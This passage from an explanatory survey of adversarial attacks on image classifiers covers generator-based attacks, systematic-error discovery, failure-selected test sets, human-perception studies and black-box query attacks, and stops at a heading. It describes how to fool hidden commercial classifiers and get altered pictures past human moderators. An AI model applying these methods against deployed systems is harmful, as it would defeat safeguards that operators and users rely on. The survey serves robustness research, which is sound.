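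|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, as tested by Huang and Tang | Denoising steps and starting noise | 92.1% | 49.7% | 45.6% |
| ScoreAdv | The same, with a reference photograph blended in | 97.6% | 51.2% | 45.6% |
| NatADiff, untargeted | Denoising steps, steered towards the overlap of two categories | 99.3% | 64.3% | 41.6% |
| Latent Transfer Attack | The compressed version of a photograph | 100% | 88.7% | 45.9% |

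DiffAttack's averages are close together, so an easier test probably explains little of Latent Transfer Attack's lead. Latent Transfer Attack is the best of the four for fooling an unknown classifier, but it makes smooth alterations to an existing photograph and can't put the object in a new pose or scene, so it is probably a poor choice for discovering new kinds of mistake. ScoreAdv's small lead over AdvDiff is weaker evidence, because the settings evidently matter more than the difference between the two methods. Dai and colleagues reported that targeted AdvDiff attacks on ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 only 14.9% of the time, while Huang and Tang measured 47.2% for nominally the same attack.

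### Damaged pictures and changed subjects

A stronger push fools the classifier more often, but it also damages the picture. When Dai and colleagues raised *s* from 0.7 to 10, objects took on noisy textures. Even their normal settings made the pictures less realistic as measured by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower when the two are more alike. FID was 12.3 for the unguided diffusion model, 16.2 for AdvDiff and 22.8 for an untargeted version that transferred better. Huang and Tang found a similar trade-off when they strengthened the push, applied it at more steps or adjusted the starting noise more often.

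Visible defects in generated pictures can inflate an attack's success rate, and a classifier's mistakes on badly garbled pictures reveal little about how it handles good ones. When Collins and colleagues targeted random wrong labels using gradients from the large transformer, NatADiff had an average success rate of 73.2%, the highest in their comparison. But the pictures had visible defects, and their FID was 88.0, compared with 53.9 for the untargeted version. Collins and colleagues conclude that the defects inflated the success rate.

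The search can also change what the picture shows. GANs are especially prone to this because a small change to a short latent vector can redraw the whole image. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for digits that had turned into other digits. The participants flagged 425 of 1,000 images from Song and colleagues' method and 102 from AdvDiff. In NatADiff, a larger μ sometimes makes the diffusion model draw the wrong object next to the right one.

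Choosing a wrong category close to the true one avoids some of the damage but makes the failures less serious. ImageNet includes many dog breeds, so the result may be one breed labelled as another. Most people couldn't tell whether the classifier or the generator got the breed wrong.

### Failures the generator cannot draw

The generator also limits which failures a search can find. A generator trained only on daytime photographs of buses will probably never produce the foggy night scene in which the classifier fails to recognize a bus. The search may then find nothing even though the classifier has serious weaknesses. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) describes this limit for Song and colleagues' attack, which keeps its generator fixed and so stops working once a classifier has learned to classify correctly every image the search can reach.

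The failures that a generator produces easily are not always the ones that occur in practice. Collins and colleagues used FID to compare their pictures with ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong. With random wrong labels as targets and gradients from ResNet-50, NatADiff's pictures were closer to ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance (77.3 against 92.4). The untargeted version fooled more classifiers and produced better-looking pictures, but they were slightly further from ImageNet-A than those from plain guidance (95.9 against 92.7).

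## Finding kinds of failure that can be described in words

An engineer who searches inside an image generator gets misclassified pictures one at a time and has to guess what they have in common. A finding such as "this classifier misses buses in fog" is more useful because the engineer can check how often the system will encounter fog, collect foggy photographs to test and train it, or tell operators not to rely on it in bad weather. A single altered picture doesn't help with any of these steps, because the cause of the failure may not affect any other picture.

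Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, call such a finding a systematic error. They mean a group of pictures that share something a person can name and that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, express the idea as a condition one can test. A description *z* of pictures in category *y* identifies a weakness if

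P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *z*, *y*) > P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *y*).

In words, the classifier has to err more often on pictures that fit the description than on pictures of the category in general.

Estimating the left side requires many pictures that fit the description, but ordinary test sets contain few photographs of unusual combinations. A text-to-image model can generate hundreds from one sentence. Because the search changes the sentence, each failure comes with a description. *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images* (2024), for example, lists "foggy" and "humid" among the words that tended to produce pictures that classifiers got wrong.

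### Three early searches

Wiles and colleagues start from random failures and work back to a description:

1. Generate many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)".
2. Keep the pictures that the classifier gets wrong and group similar ones.
3. Have a captioning model describe each group.
4. Generate new pictures from the caption and measure the error rate again.
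5. Test the caption's sentences separately to find a shorter one that still raises the error rate.

For flies, the search found the phrase "it is on a flower", which raised a ResNet-50's error rate from 0.48% to 4.11% and made it label flies as bees 497 times as often. The ratio is so large mainly because the original rate of this mistake was tiny. Even on flowers, only about one fly in 140 was labelled as a bee.

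The effect also appeared with pictures from other sources. The classifier labelled 9 of 30 flies on flowers generated by DALL·E 2 as bees, but none of 30 flies from the plain prompt. With photographs from Google Image Search, the figures were 2 of 30 and none of 30. The error rates are less trustworthy. The same classifier gets 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test set wrong, so generated flies are evidently easier to recognise than real ones.

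The search can also miss prompts that cause more errors than those it finds. It found that a green background makes the classifier more likely to label a Persian cat a snow leopard, but a prompt that put the cat in snow produced this error five times as often.

Metzen and colleagues listed the possible descriptions in advance. For minivans, they combined viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background into 18,720 descriptions. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three features appeared at least once. They generated 16 pictures for each tested description, then ranked the descriptions by the classifier's median confidence in a particular wrong label.

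One of the worst failures occurred on rear views of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 labelled 25% of these pictures "snowplow". A newer network, ConvNeXt-B, did so for only 1%, so the pictures probably did show minivans. For a third network, a transformer, changing any one feature caused no such errors, but the full combination led it to label 300 of 1,000 minivan pictures "snowplow", so a search that changes one feature at a time would have missed this failure.

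Metzen and colleagues then found 16 real photographs that matched the description. VGG16 mislabelled eight of them as snowploughs, and ConvNeXt-B mislabelled six. The sample is small, but the generated pictures alone had suggested that ConvNeXt-B would almost never make this mistake.

The method can also expose errors that affect particular groups of people. One classifier gave the label "ape" to up to 25% of generated pictures of elderly African men with long hair.

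*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photographs, so each edited picture can be compared with its original. One model captions the photograph, a language model changes one element of the caption, and an image editor makes the matching change to the picture. On 15 ImageNet categories, these edits lowered the accuracy of four classifiers by 4.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Background changes had the largest effect. In one photograph, ResNet-50 no longer recognised a dog sled after the editor replaced the huskies with schnauzers.

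As a control, Prabhu and colleagues passed the photographs through the editor without changing the captions, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. The editor's processing alone therefore does little harm, but this control can't detect edits that remove the object. In a study with 15 participants and 50 edited pictures, the original label was still plausible for 95% of the pictures. If the other 5% were counted as classifier errors, they would account for most of the average drop in accuracy for some classifiers. The findings about particular categories are stronger evidence because anyone can check the pictures.

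### Adversarial Scenario Attack

These three systems look for descriptions that cause errors across a category. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, try to make the classifier fail on one given photograph, and use its answers to choose the next edit. Their Adversarial Scenario Attack sees only the classifier's confidence scores and can submit at most 100 pictures per photograph. It works in rounds:

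1. A multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, receives the photograph, its label and the results so far. It proposes three edits: a new background, a change in the weather or atmosphere, and a change of material or colour.
2. An image editor carries out each edit on the original photograph.
3. The classifier scores each edited picture.
4. If the classifier gets one wrong, the language model compares it with the original. The attack ends if the main object is intact and the edit looks plausible. Otherwise, the model writes a sentence about the problem, which it will see in the next round.
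5. If no picture has passed, the program takes the highest-scoring edit and adds the others one at a time. It keeps an addition only if the score rises.
6. In the next round, the language model proposes more specific versions of the best edit and avoids features of the losing ones. The best combination stays in the running.

The score for an editing instruction *p* is the margin

*J*(*p*) = max over *c* ≠ *y* of *F*꜀(*x*ₚ) − *F*ᵧ(*x*ₚ),

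where *x*ₚ is the edited picture, *F*꜀ is the classifier's confidence in category *c*, and *y* is the true label. Suppose a snowy background leaves a classifier 50% confident of "bus" and 30% confident of "snowplough". The margin is −0.20, and the attack has not yet succeeded. If dusk light as well changes these figures to 38% and 42%, the margin rises to 0.04 and the classifier is wrong. The first round takes at most five queries, three for the separate edits and two for combinations.

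Song, Go and Jung tested the attack on 1,000 photographs and compared it with four earlier attacks under the same query limit. The table gives the best result from the four earlier attacks for each classifier. Vision Mamba and MambaVision are state-space models, a newer type that processes a picture as a sequence.

| Classifier | Type | Adversarial Scenario Attack | Average queries per success | Best earlier attack |
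|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin | Transformer | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.9% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
| Vision Mamba | State-space | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision | State-space | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarially trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

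The comparison favours the new attack because it can replace the whole background, while most earlier attacks must keep each pixel close to its original value. Even so, the last two rows confirm that adversarial training on small pixel changes gives little protection against other kinds of change.

An instruction that works on one photograph may not work on others. To test this, Song, Go and Jung applied the successful instructions, unchanged, to 50 new photographs from each of 430 categories. When the instructions had been found against Swin, Swin mislabelled 36.7% of the new photographs, and ten other classifiers mislabelled 31.6% to 58.0%. Instructions found against ConvNeXt and Vision Mamba gave similar results.

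These figures include photographs that the classifiers would have got wrong without any edit. ResNet-50 mislabelled 47% to 50% of the edited photographs, but the ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues used gets about 24% of ordinary ImageNet pictures wrong. If the two networks are similarly accurate, the edits roughly doubled the errors. (The count also scores a category as zero if the attack found no instruction for it, which pushes the figures down.)

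The instructions also worked no better on the classifier they were found against than on the others, so they may describe scenes that are hard for image classifiers in general. Editing the same photographs with instructions that had never fooled any classifier would show how much of the effect comes from the search rather than from changing the background at all.

Other recent systems apply the same idea to other kinds of model. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests what might cause errors in a system that locates objects in photographs, and a vision-language model checks these suggestions against image regions. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a questioner to ask questions that another model answers wrongly. The questioner found 126 failures, a modest gain over the 109 found by the best untrained alternative.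 Trained questioners also found failures in 11 skills that no alternative had explored.

### Mistakes by the editor and the verifier

Image generators often fail to draw what the prompt describes. For example, one generator was asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon and drew the lemon without a visible saltshaker. *FineGRAIN* (2025) distinguishes 27 kinds of these failures, and *FailureAtlas* (2025) describes an automated search for more. Wiles and colleagues estimate that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time, even for unambiguous prompts, which is three times the error rate they measured for flies. When a classifier is very accurate, the generator's mistakes could easily outnumber the classifier's.

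Generators also distort how often things occur. About 9% of the crayfish that Wiles and colleagues generated were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature. A search may therefore find a weakness on blue crayfish that would almost never matter.

A verifier can catch some bad pictures, but the search tends to find the ones the verifier misses. In Adversarial Scenario Attack, the search continues until a picture fools the classifier and passes the verifier. The better the classifier, the more the result depends on the verifier's accuracy. Song, Go and Jung use the same small language model to propose edits and to judge them, so the model may accept an odd picture for the same reason it proposed the edit.

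Some systems use CLIP to check whether a picture still matches its label. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) points out that this check may not work if CLIP is also the target, because a picture that fools CLIP would fail it.

Some failures are also hard to put into words. A classifier labelled one picture of a crayfish "chainlink fence", for a reason obvious to anyone who saw the picture. The caption mentioned the animal's colour and antennae but not that reason, so new pictures made from the caption would not reproduce the error.

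### Photographs selected because a classifier failed

Test designers can search through real photographs instead of generating pictures. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this in *Natural Adversarial Examples* to build ImageNet-A, which has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories. They downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They discarded any photograph that either version classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often each confusion could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. The first filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those.

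Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate images and could then describe many of the failures. Classifiers associated snow with shovels, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. These descriptions are hypotheses from people who had seen the pictures, and are not backed by measured error rates like those Wiles and colleagues obtained.

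A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, although ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of normal photographs in the same categories right. The researchers estimate their own accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Other designs also did badly. The larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1% and the transformer DeiT-base scored 28.2%, so the weaknesses are not limited to the ResNet-50s used to filter the images. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its accuracy on the rest. Training on many failures is evidently not enough to fix a classifier if the failures have many different causes.

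The filter makes some comparisons unfair. Suppose classifiers A and B each get 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and 50 of these errors are the same. A test made of A's errors would give A a score of 0% and B a score of 50%, although they are equally accurate. A test made of B's errors would reverse the result. A third classifier that resembles A will probably share more of A's errors and also score too low on the first test. The low scores on ImageNet-A therefore show that some photographs are difficult for many classifiers, but not how often a classifier fails in use. Part of DeiT-base's lead over ResNet-50 may also come from the choice of filter.

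### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies failure-based selection to current multimodal language models, which answer questions in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories. The test has 136 families of four similar questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. For each question, at least one model on a panel had to fail at least once in four tries. At least three of four people had to answer the first question in each family correctly.

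The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model got a whole family of four questions right when it answered each question four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

Much of this drop follows from the scoring rule, since a model fails a family if it gets even one of 16 answers wrong. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a family score of only about 70%. Its actual score was much higher because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right. The questions a model never gets right are easier for an engineer to find and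 describe.

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). One of the tested models assigned these causes, but a second model's classification put the share for perception at 72%. That share depends on the mix of questions, 58% of which include pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from low to high increased its family score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only three on vision.

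"Easy for people" needs qualifying, because individual participants working without tools answered 90.8% of the first questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try accuracy. But people and models had trouble with different things. In the larger pool of candidate questions, people did best on vision, where the models did worst.

Sixteen of the 18 models came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions, so the filter did not select against those models directly, but it may have selected against models related to them. By the end, the panel had three Gemini models, three Claude models and only one GPT model, so a weakness found only in Gemini or Claude models had more chances to get a question into the test than one found only in GPT models. GPT models took first, second, fourth and sixth place. They may well be better at these tasks, but the panel's makeup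 could have widened their lead.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) argues that test designers should establish what people can solve separately from how models perform. Its 2,876 visual questions were easy for people by design, but current models showed consistent weaknesses on them.

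## Checking that people still see the original object

A reported failure counts only if people would still give the altered picture its original label, whether or not they notice the alteration. A bus recoloured bright purple looks odd, but it is still a bus, so a classifier that labels it a snowplough is wrong. An engineer looking for such mistakes only needs people to still see a bus, but an attacker whose picture has to get past a human moderator also needs the alteration to go unnoticed.

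### Ways of checking

A pixel budget, which limits how much an attack can change each pixel, is meant to ensure that people still see the original object, but it can fail. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 test pictures no longer fit their label after an attack within 8/255 on a leading robust classifier. A budget also doesn't work for recoloured or newly generated pictures.

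A similarity score measures how close the altered picture is to the original. But changing the few pixels that turn a 3 into an 8 can affect which object people see more than replacing the entire background. A model used as a judge can identify what a picture shows, but it may share the target classifier's weaknesses.

Asking people what they see is the most direct check, although their answers depend on the options they get. For *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), three annotators identified the main subject of each of 5,400 attacked pictures from four options: the true category, the label the attacker wanted and two distractors. They chose the true category more than 99.7% of the time, but because there was no "cannot tell" option, an annotator could have identified a badly damaged subject by elimination. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes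 a harder test, in which six people chose among ten categories with no time limit. They were right more than 93% of the time on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns that fool many classifiers.

### SCOOTER: can people tell that a picture was altered?

Papers on unrestricted attacks often claim that people cannot see the changes. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested this claim, and began by defining what such an attack has to achieve. Take a picture *x* that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier *f* gets right. An alteration that is not subject to a pixel budget turns *x* into *x*′. Then *x*′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

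1. The label that people most often give to *x*′ is the one they most often give to *x*.
2. *f* gives *x*′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. When people rate how modified pictures look, the average ratings for altered pictures and for pictures from the original collection differ by at most a tolerance Δ.

This is narrower than Song and colleagues' original use of the term. It leaves out pictures generated from scratch, and the purple bus fails the third condition. But an altered picture only has to look as genuine as the many old, badly lit photographs in ImageNet, so it doesn't have to look perfect.

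Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants had to pass a colour-blindness test with five images, then pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Six extra items checked whether participants were paying attention. Some of these were photographs with a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Anyone who failed two of the six was excluded. Of 599 people invited, 346 gave usable answers, for a total of 34,600 ratings. About 100 people failed the colour test after reporting normal colour vision, in some cases probably through carelessness.

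Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which an attack passes only if the data rule out a difference of more than 0.2 points in either direction. With an ordinary significance test, finding no difference wouldn't show that two groups are alike, because a small study can easily miss one. The researchers based the 0.2-point tolerance on how much the average rating of real photographs varied when they repeatedly drew smaller groups of participants from the first three experiments.

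All six attacks failed. The target was a ResNet-50 hardened against pixel changes of up to 4/255. The first three attacks change colours and the others use diffusion models:

| Attack | Success against the classifier | Average rating, real pictures | Average rating, attacked pictures | Gap | Attacked pictures flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 | 89.1% |
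| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 | 61.4% |

AdvPP came closest, but its gap was still more than five times the tolerance. It also made people less sure about the real photographs, which they rated lower on average than in the other experiments. NCF, which fooled the classifier most often, was the easiest for people to spot. SemanticAdv, which shifts the colours of the whole picture, was harder for people to spot than the more elaborate colour attacks.

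The test was hard for the attacks, because fooling a hardened classifier probably requires bigger changes than fooling an ordinary one. The participants also knew that some pictures were altered and had just practised finding them, so a moderator scrolling through uploads would presumably notice less. Even so, the gaps are so large that vigilance is unlikely to explain them all.

The participants never said what the pictures showed, so the ratings test only the third condition. A classifier can still be wrong about a picture that everyone recognises as edited. The original label is most doubtful for ACA, which redraws the whole picture into one that only vaguely resembles the original.

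### Replacing the raters

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o could rate all of an attack's pictures for less than $5. They gave it the same scale as the human raters and counted an attacked picture as correctly flagged if its rating was negative. GPT-4o rated 95.8% of real photographs as real and flagged roughly 90% or more of the pictures from four attacks.

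GPT-4o, however, missed most of AdvPP's pictures and on average rated them as real (0.50). Using it to reject crude attacks early can still save money, but a good rating from it proves little, because it did worst on the attack that people also found hardest to spot. Newer models may do better, but someone would first have to check them against human ratings.

The 15 similarity scores that compare each altered picture with its original did worse. TOPIQ was the most consistent of them, but its correlation with people's ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA.

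Scores that compare whole collections of pictures, such as FID, were misleading. One of them ranked NCF far ahead of the other attacks and AdvPP last, almost the reverse of what people thought. Sample size may explain some of this. The comparison used only successful attacks, about 2,700 pictures for NCF and 240 for AdvPP, and these distances tend to be larger for small collections.

### Attacks that mislead people

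If an adversarial example is defined as a picture that people and a classifier label differently, then people can never be fooled by one. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, avoided this problem by taking the label of the unaltered photograph as the right answer. People with unlimited time generally still gave that label to the altered photograph, so the researchers could test whether people who saw the altered version only briefly would get it wrong.

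The researchers attacked ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. They limited the change to each pixel to 32 colour levels out of 255, which is large enough to see. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserved its strength but made it almost harmless to networks.

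People made more mistakes with the attack than with the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what is evidently the same experiment and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. When Elsayed and colleagues showed people, for example, an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers, people chose the attacker's category more often than chance, so the attack did more than make pictures harder to see.

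Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the budget to between 2 and 16 levels. In their most convincing experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they judged which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. The question affected which version people chose, so they were not merely picking the sharper or less damaged one.

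The effect on people is tiny. At a budget of 2 levels, they chose the version the attack predicted 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that wasn't used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. The experiment could detect such a small bias because 389 people took part. When people had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a far stronger effect by attacking adversarially trained networks. Their 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. At an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Neither attacks of the same size on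 an ordinary network nor blending in a real photograph of the intended animal had much effect on people's answers.

An L2 budget of 30 allows a typical change of about 20/255 per colour value in these pictures, well above 8/255. The budget is still less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so short viewing times don't explain the result.

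It is doubtful whether Gaziv and colleagues' participants were fooled. Elsayed and colleagues could rely on viewers with unlimited time to judge the correct label, but they warned that an attack that also worked on those viewers would require a better way to decide on it. If an attack on a hardened network adds enough dog features to a picture of a frog, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. In that case, Gaziv and colleagues' result is good evidence that a small L2 distance doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same, but weaker evidence that people make the same mistakes as machines.

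Researchers also disagree about how well people can guess a machine's wrong answers. Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people reliably anticipated the machine's label for many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement between people and machines was weak and came largely from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled which images and answers people saw, agreement fell to near chance.

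People can therefore be fooled too, but small changes fool machines far more easily. Part of that difference may come from how researchers attack each. They can follow a network's gradient but can't do this with a brain, so every attack on people was built on networks and had to transfer to people. Nobody knows how well a person would withstand a direct attack.

Hardened networks still categorize pictures differently from people, though they share some of the same sensitivities. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two hardened classifiers labelled differently, for example as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the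 majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The average of about 50% follows from the design, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers, exactly one agrees with the person. None of the four classifiers was consistently the one that agreed. The results for 17 other hardened classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, are easier to interpret. On average, these classifiers matched an individual person's answer 67.3% of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not clearly agree with people more often.

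### Pictures that only the classifier recognises

A classifier can also keep its answer after people have lost sight of the object. Borji studied this reverse case in 2026 with an attack that sets a minimum change instead of a maximum:

1. Start from a photograph that the classifier gets right, and compute the gradient of the loss for the right label.
2. Move the picture in the direction that lowers the loss, keeping every value between 0 and 1.
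3. If the picture is closer to the original than the minimum distance, push it outwards to that distance.
4. Repeat, for 60 steps in all.

In Borji's five-person pilot, the target was a ResNet-18 that stayed confident of the right label throughout. The participants also labelled pictures with random noise of equal L2 length, and they could answer "cannot tell":

| Minimum L2 distance | People right, attacked pictures | People right, equal noise | "Cannot tell", attacked pictures |
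|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 85% | 85% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 0% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 37% |
| 12 | 9% | 8% | 78% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 83% |

Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. At a distance of 16, the typical change to each value is about 74/255.

Each figure for attacked pictures is based on 12 to 40 answers. The drop in people's recognition is too large to be chance, but the differences between attacked and noisy pictures are not reliable. People may have stopped recognizing the object simply because so much of the picture had changed. Surprisingly, the classifier's confidence never fell.

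Borji also used a second network, VGG-11, as a stand-in for people. At a distance of 16, it recognised 48.5% of the attacked pictures and 14.5% of the noisy ones. People recognised only 8% of the attacked pictures, so VGG-11 greatly overstated how recognisable they were. CLIP was closer, at 24%. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet categories, which Borji didn't test on people, CLIP recognised 33% of the most heavily attacked pictures and 61% of those with an equal amount of noise, so there the attack seems to have destroyed more of the content than noise did.

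The usual defences did not help. A network with 45% robust accuracy against projected gradient descent (PGD) still kept the original label on every picture attacked at the largest distance. This is unsurprising, since adversarial training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when a picture changes.

An earlier experiment suggests that such training can even worsen the problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit but the classifier would keep its original answer. They then had 40 people label the results. When the alteration changed which digit people saw, the classifiers that best resisted ordinary attacks tended to agree with people least often.

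## Fooling systems the attacker cannot inspect or control

Most of the attacks described so far had two advantages that an attacker outside a laboratory usually lacks. The attacking program could compute gradients through the target classifier, and the classifier received the altered picture exactly as the program produced it. But companies keep the weights of their commercial models secret, and a camera filming a printed sign records it at an unpredictable angle and in unpredictable light.

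Both problems have much the same solution, which is to average over what the attacker doesn't know. If the model is hidden, the attacker collects *M* surrogate models, *f*₁ to *f*_M, and tries to

maximise (1/*M*) · Σₘ *L*(*f*ₘ(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ in *A*.

If the viewing conditions are unknown, the attacker picks a range of transformations *t*, such as rotations, blurring and changes of brightness, and tries to

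maximise the average of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*′)), *y*) over random choices of *t*.

A simplified calculation shows how much averaging gradients across surrogates can help. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all models share and a private part of length 3 that points in an unrelated direction for each model. A step of length 1 along one surrogate's gradient raises that surrogate's loss by √10, or about 3.16, but raises a hidden model's loss by only 0.32. If the step instead follows the average gradient of *M* surrogates, the private parts partly cancel, and the hidden model's loss rises by 1/√(1 + 9/*M*). That is 0.55 with four surrogates and 0.80 with sixteen, and it cannot exceed 1. Averaging also weakens the attack on the surrogates, so with four of them, each one's loss rises by only about 1.80.

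### Asking the hidden model

An attacker who can submit pictures to the target may not need a surrogate. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can use them to estimate its gradient. The obvious way is to raise and lower each colour value slightly, one at a time, and compare the scores, but a 224 × 224 picture has 150,528 values, so one estimate would take 301,056 queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once, in random directions. Their estimate of the gradient is

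(1/2*n*σ) · Σᵢ [*L*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *L*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ)] · *u*ᵢ.

Each *u*ᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, σ is a small step size, and *n* is the number of directions tried. For small steps, the difference in brackets is about 2σ times the dot product of *u*ᵢ and the true gradient. The sum therefore adds directions that raise the loss and subtracts those that lower it, while the components perpendicular to the gradient cancel on average.

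A gradient estimate from 50 directions, which takes 100 queries, is still poor. Its alignment with the true gradient is about 0.018, where 1 is perfect. But that is about seven times better than a single random direction, which typically scores 0.0026, and an attack with many steps can succeed with inaccurate estimates. Doubling the alignment takes four times as many queries.

On ImageNet photographs, with perturbations limited to about 13/255, Ilyas and colleagues got a chosen wrong label 99.2% of the time, using a median of 11,550 queries. Other searches use scores without estimating a gradient. SPOOF made fooling images by colouring single pixels at random. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, recolours random squares and keeps the changes that raise the loss.

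Bare labels give the attacker much less to work with, because nearly every small change leaves the label as it was. The label is informative only near the decision boundary, so attacks of this kind search there. HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2020), works roughly as follows:

1. Start from a picture that the target already gives the wrong label, such as a photograph of something else.
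2. Blend it with the original photograph, and use binary search to find the blend at which the label changes. Ten queries narrow the position down to about a thousandth of the distance.
3. Submit many slightly noisy copies of this blend. Add up the noise from the copies that get the wrong label, and subtract the noise from those that get the right one.
4. Move the picture in the resulting direction, which leads away from the region with the right label.
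5. Return to step 2. Each round usually ends closer to the original photograph.

Step 3 is the same estimate as before, with each score replaced by +1 or −1. This discards information, so the attack needs more queries. When Ilyas and colleagues gave their own attack only labels, it still succeeded 90% of the time, but the median number of queries rose to about 2.7 million. The owner of a commercial service would charge for those queries and would probably notice millions of nearly identical pictures from one customer.

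### Attacking a copy instead

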